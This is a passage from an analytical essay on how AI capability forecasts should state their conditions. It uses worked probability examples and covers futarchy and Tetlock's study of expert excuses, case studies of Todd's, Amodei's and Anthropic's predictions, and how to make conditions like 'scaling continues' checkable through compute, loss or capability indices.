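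Forecasters can also publish the same number while disagreeing on every probability behind it. A third forecaster might think compute is 90% likely to keep growing but give X only a 38% chance if it does and 8% if it doesn't. This comes to 35%, the same as the second forecaster's number.

The formula can help to work out how much of a public disagreement is real. The AI Futures Project called SAR in 2027 likely if nobody substantially slows development. Mowshowitz presented his own estimate, somewhat under 50%, as a disagreement, but he gave no such condition for it. If he meant it as an overall forecast, the two views could differ little or not at all. For example, someone who gives SAR in 2027 a 55% chance without a slowdown and no chance with one, and gives a slowdown a 15% chance, should give an overall forecast of about 47%.

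A slowdown condition probably can't explain the whole gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 more than a 50% chance, and Erdil gives it around 20%. If only Kokotajlo's figure assumed no slowdown and the two otherwise agreed, the chance of no slowdown could be at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%, so Erdil would have to think a substantial slowdown more likely than not. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so the two probably disagree about the technology.

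### The case for the conditional number

A government deciding whether to intervene has good reason to prefer forecasts that assume no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's now do. An estimate of a 35% chance of X does not help ministers decide whether to act if it already accounts for the likelihood that they will act to prevent X.

An overall forecast can also change the thing it predicts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper related to prediction market design, calls such predictions "performative" and mentions voters who respond to election predictions. An alarming forecast might persuade a government to slow AI development, which could make the forecast wrong.

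Suppose X has a 60% chance of happening without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown equals the overall probability of X that the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 60%, a slowdown becomes 60% likely and the true overall chance of X drops to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after people react to it is 40%.

Sometimes no unconditional forecast can be correct once it is published. Suppose the government slows AI development if the published forecast is above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. If the forecaster publishes more than 50%, the true chance of the predicted outcome becomes 10%. If the forecaster publishes 50% or less, it becomes 60%. The conditional forecast, 60% without a slowdown, is correct either way. It could still mislead if publishing it changed something else, for example by encouraging rival companies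 to race.

The chance of X after a slowdown is especially hard to estimate, because a slowdown could mean many things. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal to slow development. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The deal might delay X by many years, and the fallback by much less. An overall forecast has to average over the deal, the fallback and the possibility that nobody does anything. This requires predicting diplomacy, and AI researchers have no special skill at that.

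*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper about AI's effect on shared human knowledge, makes another argument for conditional forecasts, that they "cannot be honestly reduced to a slogan". Even if that's true, most people who dropped conditions from AI forecasts did so to summarize, not to deceive, and a conditional forecast without its condition is more misleading than an overall forecast quoted in full.

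### The case for the overall number

The city with the retraining programme can't control global compute growth or American policy. It has to plan for whatever happens, so it needs P(A). The same is true of a pension fund, a university planning its courses, or the government of a small country. Giving them only P(A|C) leaves them to estimate the chance of C themselves, and many will treat the conditional number as the overall one.

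Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers test their strategy against several scenarios instead of choosing one. This works well when one strategy does reasonably well in all of them. But the retraining programme is worth its cost in some scenarios and wastes money in others, so the city has to decide how likely each one is.

Overall forecasts also leave the forecaster fewer excuses. If AI can't do X by 2030, someone who forecast it "if progress continues unhindered" can nearly always find a hindrance, such as a delayed chip factory or a training run postponed for safety. The stricter the condition, the easier this gets. A forecaster who gave an overall probability was supposed to have allowed for such hindrances already. One miss doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but it counts against the forecaster's record.

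The Karger survey is good evidence that forecasters can give both overall and conditional forecasts. Respondents gave overall forecasts, forecasts for each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress), and the probability of each scenario. With all of these, Karger and colleagues could separate two sources of disagreement about the long-run economy, which they could not have done with overall forecasts alone. The disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

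The scenario forecasts also showed uncertainty that wasn't visible in the overall forecasts. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but in the rapid scenario their 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of its condition

A conditional forecast may not tell governments what will happen if they do nothing. P(A|C) is the chance of A in the futures where C happens to be true. Those futures may differ from the rest in other ways, so P(A|C) need not equal the chance of A if somebody makes C true, which statisticians write as P(A|do(C)).

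An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose AI technology is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to improve, and a government is much more likely to slow it down if it turns out to be easy:

| Technology | Chance | Chance that the government slows it | Chance of X with a slowdown | Chance of X without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to improve | 50% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Hard to improve | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

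Out of 100 futures, the government slows AI in 45, and AI can do X in about 20 of those, or 45%. In the other 55, AI can do X in 13 or 14, or 25%. A slowdown nearly halves the chance of X when the technology is easy to improve, and halves it when it is hard. But because X is more likely in the futures with a slowdown, a careless reader might conclude that a slowdown makes AI progress faster. X would have a 28% chance if the government slowed AI in every future, and a 50% chance if it never did.

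A minister who wants to know what happens if the government does nothing needs the 50%. The 25% is low because governments in this example mostly do nothing when there is little to worry about. The AI Futures Project's phrase about going as fast as is technically feasible suggests that it has something like the 50% in mind. A forecaster could make this explicit by writing "if governments left AI alone, whatever the technology turned out to be like". The formula for the overall forecast uses the 25% and the 45% instead, which give 34% in this example. Using the 50% and the 28% would wrongly give 40%.

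This difference is central to a long argument about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets. In such a market, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition isn't met. A company's board might run one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it doesn't, then choose the option with the higher price.

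The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices are conditional probabilities and so are unreliable guides to action. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. Similarly, traders might expect a higher risk of nuclear war if an American president imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine, partly because a president who did that would probably take other risks too.

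*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* also argues that letting the market decide does not solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. They receive a dollar per contract if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and they get a refund. When a user of the prediction site Manifold ran this experiment, the price of coin B quickly rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

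One commenter objected that this works only as long as a trader's own bids don't trigger the coin flip. A trader who expects to trigger it can't count on a refund, so they have good reason to stop bidding. On this view, prices for unlikely options can be badly wrong while the market still picks the best option.

Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he attributes the bias to decisions that use information arriving after traders set the price. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests clearly announcing the moment of decision, letting insiders trade, or having the market decide directly. He also suggests rejecting about 5% of accepted proposals at random, which would work like a small randomised trial.

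Hanson's remedies could well work for a company that controls when and how it decides. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that using random decisions to give traders the right incentives means sometimes choosing an option they expect to be worse. If such choices are made very rare, the organiser risks large losses.

None of this helps much with AI forecasts. A forecaster publishes a date in 2026, and a government then uses evidence about AI that arrives throughout 2027 to decide whether to intervene. Hanson warns against this order of events, and no government will choose at random whether to pause AI.

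It is better to ask forecasters directly about the effect of an action. Karger and colleagues asked what effect each of six policies would have by itself. Economists thought retraining support would raise the share of people in the labour force by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. If the survey had asked for the share *given that* the government adopted retraining support, their answers might have been lower than their forecasts without the policy, because heavy job losses would make a government more likely to adopt it.

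In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the share of people in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, but attributed only about half of the fall to AI. No experiment can check these judgments, but they at least address the policymaker's question about AI's effect.

### Which number for which reader

A government deciding whether to slow AI needs two forecasts, one of the effects of acting and one of the effects of not acting. A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives it only half of the comparison. The government also needs to know what kind of slowdown the other forecast assumes.

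Planners who can't influence the condition need the overall forecast. Journalists with room for only one number also need the overall forecast, because it has no condition for the next writer to drop. If the forecaster hasn't published one, the journalist should print the conditional forecast with its condition instead of guessing the overall number.

To find out why they disagree, researchers should compare their forecasts under the same condition, then compare how likely they think that condition is.

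A forecaster can serve most of these readers by publishing P(A|C), P(A|not C) and P(C), which together give the overall forecast. P(C) is worth stating even as a rough guess, because readers who disagree can replace it with their own estimate. Given the forecasts of 60% with compute growth and 10% without, a reader who thinks growth has a 20% chance of continuing gets an overall forecast of 20%. The AI Futures Project's conditional dates would be more useful to planners if it published even a rough probability of a slowdown beside them.

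## What does a hit or a miss show when the condition was never stated?

A forecaster who states a condition in advance can fairly ask for the forecast to be annulled if the condition fails. A forecaster who never stated a condition can still name one after a miss, and readers then have to judge whether it was part of the forecast all along. After a hit, the same forecaster has no reason to mention that any condition failed.

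### How experts explain failed predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied these explanations among experts on world politics. For work published in 1998 and 1999, he collected their predictions about countries such as the Soviet Union and South Africa, then went back to them once the results were known. Most of the experts who had been wrong had barely changed their views. Tetlock sorted their explanations into five kinds:

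- The condition never held. A government did not really try the reform that was supposed to bring growth, for example.
- The condition held, but an unexpected event broke the link between it and the outcome.
- The outcome almost happened.
- The outcome has not happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is so unpredictable that one failure says nothing about the theory behind the forecast.

Experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last said it might have lasted if not for two exceptional leaders, de Klerk and Mandela.

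Tetlock stressed that any of these explanations can be correct. But the experts who had been most confident were the most likely to use them, which suggests that some were protecting their reputations. Experts who relied on them heavily tended to stay as confident as before, while those who were wrong and did not use them tended to change their minds.

The experts also accepted near misses that excused their own forecasts, but when told that history had almost gone against a theory they favoured, they tended to call the suggestion implausible or say that the different outcome would have mattered little. Both habits were strongest in experts who scored high on "need for closure", a preference for definite answers.

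### When is it fair to say that the condition failed?

Blaming a missed forecast on an unmet condition is fair if the forecaster wrote the condition down beside the forecast. It can also be fair if every reader would have assumed the condition. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores, for example, assumes that there will be no nuclear war without saying so. The difficult cases are events such as a fall in investment or new export controls, which some readers would expect the forecaster to have allowed for and others would not.

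A good test of an excuse based on an unstated condition is whether the forecaster would also have declined credit for a hit. If a chip shortage excuses a miss, then a hit despite the shortage doesn't confirm the conditional forecast either. The excuse is more credible if the forecaster gives it before the outcome is known. A forecaster who says in 2027 that compute has stopped growing, and that a forecast for 2030 therefore no longer applies, gives up credit for a possible hit, while one who first says so in 2031 already knows the forecast missed. The condition must also have failed by enough to explain the miss. A training run that starts three weeks late can't explain an error of two years.

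Forecasters can make a poor record look well calibrated by excusing only their misses. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts, each with a 60% probability, and only three come true. If they find a failed condition for five of the seven misses and drop those forecasts, they are left with three hits out of five, which matches the 60% they forecast.

Even when a forecaster can fairly excuse a miss because the condition failed, the excuse applies only to the conditional forecast, P(A|C), and not to an overall one. Anyone who treated the condition as nearly certain was wrong about the condition, whatever they got right about AI.

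Most of the usual conditions can excuse a forecast only if it predicted a milestone too early. A chip shortage or a government ban would delay AI, so either could explain why a milestone did not arrive on time, but not why it arrived three years ahead of the forecast.

Forecasters can also look for failures in advance. In a 2001 study, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to consider specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently, and the experts became less sure that its peaceful end had been inevitable. But people give detailed stories too much weight, and some of the experts ended up with probabilities that contradicted each other.

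### What each combination of results shows

In the running example, AI will be able to do X by the end of 2030 if training compute keeps growing. There are four possible results:

| | AI can do X by the end of 2030 | AI cannot do X by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute kept growing | Evidence for the conditional forecast | Evidence against the conditional forecast, though one miss is weak evidence against a 60% forecast |
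| Compute stopped growing | No test of the conditional forecast, but it refutes anyone who said X was impossible without continued growth | No test of the conditional forecast, though it fits the claim that X needs continued growth |

Suppose the forecaster gives X a 60% chance if compute keeps growing, and a sceptic gives it 20% on the same condition. If compute grows and X arrives, the forecaster gave that result three times the probability the sceptic did. If compute grows and X does not arrive, the sceptic gave that result twice the probability the forecaster did (80% against 40%). If compute stops growing, these numbers give no reason to prefer either of them. They may also have disagreed about whether compute would grow, and in that case someone who gave growth a 50% chance did better than someone who gave it 90%.

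The newspaper's readers, who never saw the condition, can also give the forecaster too much credit. If compute stops growing and X arrives anyway, they will count the forecast as a success, although the forecaster may have thought X very unlikely without that growth.

### Todd's drivers kept working, but his numbers were too low

Benjamin Todd's forecasts belong in the top row, because his four drivers of progress have kept working so far. In March 2025 he also listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. These were not formal forecasts, and he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

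He made formal forecasts in August 2025, when he joined a forecasting panel called LEAP. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. Of his five formal forecasts, three were still within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow.

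The drivers had held, so the error was in the link between the condition and the outcome. Todd had underestimated how much a year of continued progress would achieve. He gives two main reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last (it did), so he often set his numbers halfway between that trend and the slower one. He had also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

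The first of these reasons also shows how a vague condition can move a forecast from one row of the table to the other. Todd took his condition to be that the four drivers would keep working. That condition held, so the result counts against him. He could instead have taken it to be that the slower, older trend would continue, which it didn't, and said that his numbers were never tested.

### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

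Other people made the same kind of error. In Todd's comparison, the public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He reports that AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

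A review by the research organisation Epoch AI is more mixed. It covers 421 people who forecast, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
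| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

At least one of these errors involved an assumption about what companies would choose to publish, rather than AI's abilities. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a high score suggests that a model would be good at cyberattacks.

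The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which the survey gave as the companies' current revenue. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the main mistake was underestimating growth.

The survey also has a clear case of a failed unstated condition, which was that OpenAI would keep persuasion as a category in its risk framework. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecaster gave it a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the question had no answer and did not count. Excusing the forecasters is fair here because the removal affected those who had said 5% and those who had said 95% equally.

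Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, so predicting next year's scores well is weak evidence that someone has the right date for human-level AI.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

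The recent misses are probably less independent than they look. One period of unexpectedly fast progress could have raised mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue. Ten forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect one mistake about the trend, and an unexpected slowdown could make the next ten too high.

Leaving out "if compute keeps growing" makes a forecast bolder than its author intended, but the result can still be too cautious if the original forecast was too low. Suppose a forecaster gave X a 40% chance if compute kept growing and 30% overall, when the best overall estimate from all the evidence would have been 60%. A newspaper that dropped the condition and printed 40% would misreport the forecaster but bring its readers closer to the best estimate. This would be luck, because the newspaper had no way of knowing that the forecaster's number was too low.

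### Ninety percent of whose code?

Company leaders were the main exception to the pattern of underestimates, but they overestimated progress only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The best-known example is from March 2025, when Dario Amodei discussed AI and jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He then said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

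The statement has two hedges, "I think" and "may", but no condition, and it doesn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to mean "90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month prediction. Entrepreneur reported that AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year". Both articles also quoted the sentence containing "may".

Whether the forecast came true depends on which code is counted and when:

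| Code counted | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 40% | Claude, for The Information, September 2025 |
| All code that reaches production | 20–25% | Claude, for The Information, September 2025 |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% | Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, October 2025 |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, October 2025 |
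| Code at Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in Fortune (2026), January 2026 |

The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys. A chatbot's reading of surveys is rough evidence, but 40% is so far below 90% that the grade is probably right for code in general.

Amodei defended the forecast that autumn, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast was false even if read as applying only to Anthropic, but he said the share might be close to 90% if it included scripts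 that people run once and throw away.

If Cherny is right, though, the more cautious half of the forecast had come true at Anthropic by January 2026, with AI writing essentially all the company's code within twelve months. The firmer claim, that AI would write 90% within six months, had missed by a few months. In February Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the 90% had "happened, at least at some places".

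The miss can't be blamed on a failed condition, because investment continued and nobody stopped the work. That leaves one of Tetlock's other explanations, that the outcome was only late, and a dispute over what the outcome was. On the narrow reading, "only late" is a reasonable defence, since an error of a few months matters little in most decisions. But it doesn't justify saying in October 2025 that the forecast had already come true.

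The eventual hit at Anthropic isn't much evidence for Amodei's larger predictions either. He told Patel that the share of code written by AI was "a very weak criterion", and complained that people had taken him to mean companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. In the same interview, he guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by only 15–20%, even though AI was writing nearly all of its code.

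### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Amodei's larger prediction is about "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. The data centre used to train it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt found that Amodei and the company had given the date in several ways:

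- Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer.
- Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House said that, "based on current research trajectories", it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- Anthropic's blog post about that submission said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

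The submission includes something like a condition, that research continues on its current path. The blog post dropped it, replaced "could" with "we expect", and shortened the time window. It also cited Amodei's essay as its source, although the essay expresses much less certainty.

None of these versions gives a probability for early 2027. Greenblatt thought some of the company's wording suggested more than 50% and some suggested perhaps 25%, so he assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

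He also had to decide what would count as a miss. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could, with little or no human help, carry out AI research, do the remote scientific work of most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields, and do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

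A miss in July 2027 would be only moderate evidence against Anthropic's judgment. A reader might start out thinking that Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the right forecast. A miss is 50% likely under the first and 94% likely under the second, so the reader should give Anthropic's forecast a 35% chance of being right after a miss (0.5 ÷ 1.44) and an 89% chance after a hit (0.5 ÷ 0.56). If Anthropic meant 80%, the forecast's chance of being right after a miss would be about 18%. The company never said which it meant, so readers can't tell how much a miss should count.

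To check the forecast before July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for it to be on track. AI would be making research engineers almost three times as fast by June, and would have fully or almost fully automated research engineering by December. He himself expected much slower progress, with AI managing nearly day-long tasks at the end of the year and making engineers about 1.75 times as fast.

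By December 2026, progress seemed to be between the two. Greenblatt had cited a trend that would have AI completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and Todd reports that AI reached that level in April. AI was also proving long-open theorems, an ability Amodei's essay lists. But the AI Futures Project still did not expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) until 2027, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than the SAR. Powerful AI by early 2027 therefore looked unlikely, though the deadline had not passed.

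Greenblatt had said in advance that a result like this would make him expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that he thought Anthropic should then expect it later. Saying so beforehand makes it harder for either side to explain the result away.

In February 2026 Amodei had already told Patel that powerful AI clearly did not exist yet, and that 2026 or 2027 was a "hunch" that could be off by a year or two. He gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years. Because he allowed for a delay beforehand, this isn't an excuse of the kind Tetlock recorded, but it makes July 2027 a much weaker test of his view. He was also 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years, and he included an invasion of Taiwan and turmoil at several AI companies in the remaining 10%. That makes the 90% an overall forecast, so neither event could excuse a miss in 2036.

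Anthropic's early-2027 forecast has no such accounting. If a government halted the training of advanced AI in January 2027 and powerful AI did not arrive, the AI Futures Project could void its November forecast, which assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's statements don't mention a slowdown, so the company's supporters would say the condition was implied and its critics would count a miss. Anthropic could prevent that argument by saying now whether its forecast assumes no such slowdown.

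## How can "scaling continues" or "world models arrive" be made checkable?

"If scaling continues" can hold by one measure and fail by another over the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) were about equally good at predicting text before their later training, so by that measure scaling had almost stopped. But according to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. People could now argue about whether a 2023 forecast of what AI would do "if scaling continues" ever applied.

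A condition is checkable if a stranger can decide from public evidence whether it held, without asking the forecaster what it meant. The forecaster therefore has to name a measure, a threshold and a date. Scaling, world models and deliberate slowdowns can each be measured in more than one reasonable way, and the choice of measure can determine whether the condition counts as met.

### Compute, loss and capability scores

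The most literal measure of scaling is training compute. Companies seldom publish it for their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. A condition based on training compute would also miss improvements in method. If a company doubles its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, what Cotra calls "effective compute" rises sixfold, but training compute only doubles.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model gives a probability, p, to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should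 use this measure to compare models and to set shared safety standards.

Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

A capability index such as ECI captures gains from any source, but its scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, with an interval of about six points. The best scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so six points is more than four months of progress. Scores can also differ between versions of the index. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 in one Epoch AI table and 153.99 in another.

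| Measure | What it leaves out | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More efficient algorithms | Companies seldom publish it |
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools | The result depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens |
| Capability index | Why the models improved | Wide margins of error, and scores that differ between versions |

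### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. By the formula, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

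The usual scaling laws predict the opposite. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall by less each year.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR looked for such a break in two capability indices, ECI and its own, and found none at the matching time in 2026. Different fits to the loss data give a speed-up of four to ten times, so the choice of fit probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

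A forecaster who defined scaling as falling loss would say that it sped up about sevenfold in 2026, while one who used ECI would say that it continued as before. In 2024, the forecaster using ECI would have reported the speedup, because ECI rose faster while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, for example by reasoning through more steps. Gains in that skill raise benchmark scores even if loss stays the same, and OpenAI's models may have relied on it more in some years than in others. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

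Another dispute is whether the 2026 drop is an acceleration at all. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. On this account, the steep line mostly reflects catching up. The two fitted lines add up to a fall of roughly 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026. Spread evenly over those four years, that would be a little under 0.05 a year, with no break in the trend.

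Anthropic's data fit this account fairly well. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

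Comparing models' loss per token could mislead even on identical text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models give a word the same probability, for a total loss of 1.4, the one that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.4 per token, and the one that splits it in two averages 0.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this.

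Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord has a further worry, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Evidence from other models makes this less of a concern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection for 19 models with downloadable weights, and the three losses correlated strongly.

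Ivanov's main result shows how much capability can grow without a fall in loss. The study fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, capability would have kept growing at 52% of its usual pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%) if loss had stopped falling. Ivanov notes that it is uncertain whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

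### Choosing a measure for the condition

ECI is public and the closest measure to what people care about, but it overlaps too much with the outcome of a capability forecast to be a good condition for one. Suppose the outcome is that AI can complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028, and the condition is that ECI keeps rising at its present rate. The forecaster might give this 90%, but only because the condition already assumes that AI will get better at much the same things. If the condition is instead that compute keeps growing, the forecaster might give 60%, and that estimate reflects a judgment about what the extra compute will achieve. ECI is a better condition for forecasts of outcomes less directly tied to AI capability, such as employment.

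A drawback of using loss is that companies control both the test and whether the results are published. Loss would also be easy to manipulate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. A company under a legal limit on loss would have a reason to try something like this. A forecaster's condition gives it much less reason, so the risk of manipulation matters more for regulation than for forecasting.

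For a capability forecast, compute is therefore usually the best condition, even though it is the crudest measure. At the threefold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours expects, compute would rise ninefold in two years. A checkable version would be:

> Scaling continues if, by 31 December 2028, Epoch AI's public estimates include a model trained with at least nine times the compute of the largest model they listed on 31 December 2026.

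AI progress could be rapid even if this condition, C, isn't met, because companies might find much more efficient methods. The forecaster would then need a reasonable estimate of P(A|not C), the probability of the forecast outcome A without C, but a stranger could still check whether C was met.

A forecaster also has to specify whose progress counts. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Growth in the industry's best score did not speed up twice. A condition about "the leading company" could therefore refer to OpenAI in one year and Anthropic in the next, and each change of leader could be mistaken for a change in the trend.

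### What would it mean for world models to arrive?

"World model" is harder to define than "scaling" because researchers use it for different things. It can mean a representation of the world inside an ordinary language model, a learned simulator in which an AI agent can practise, or the kind of system that LeCun wants to build in place of language models.

Language models already have internal representations of at least some simple worlds. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

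Such representations can be badly flawed even when the model performs well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on taxi routes in New York. The models gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that do not exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut accuracy to 67%. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Fable 5's completion of Pokémon FireRed is more recent evidence, though the game came out in 2004 and many guides to it are online.

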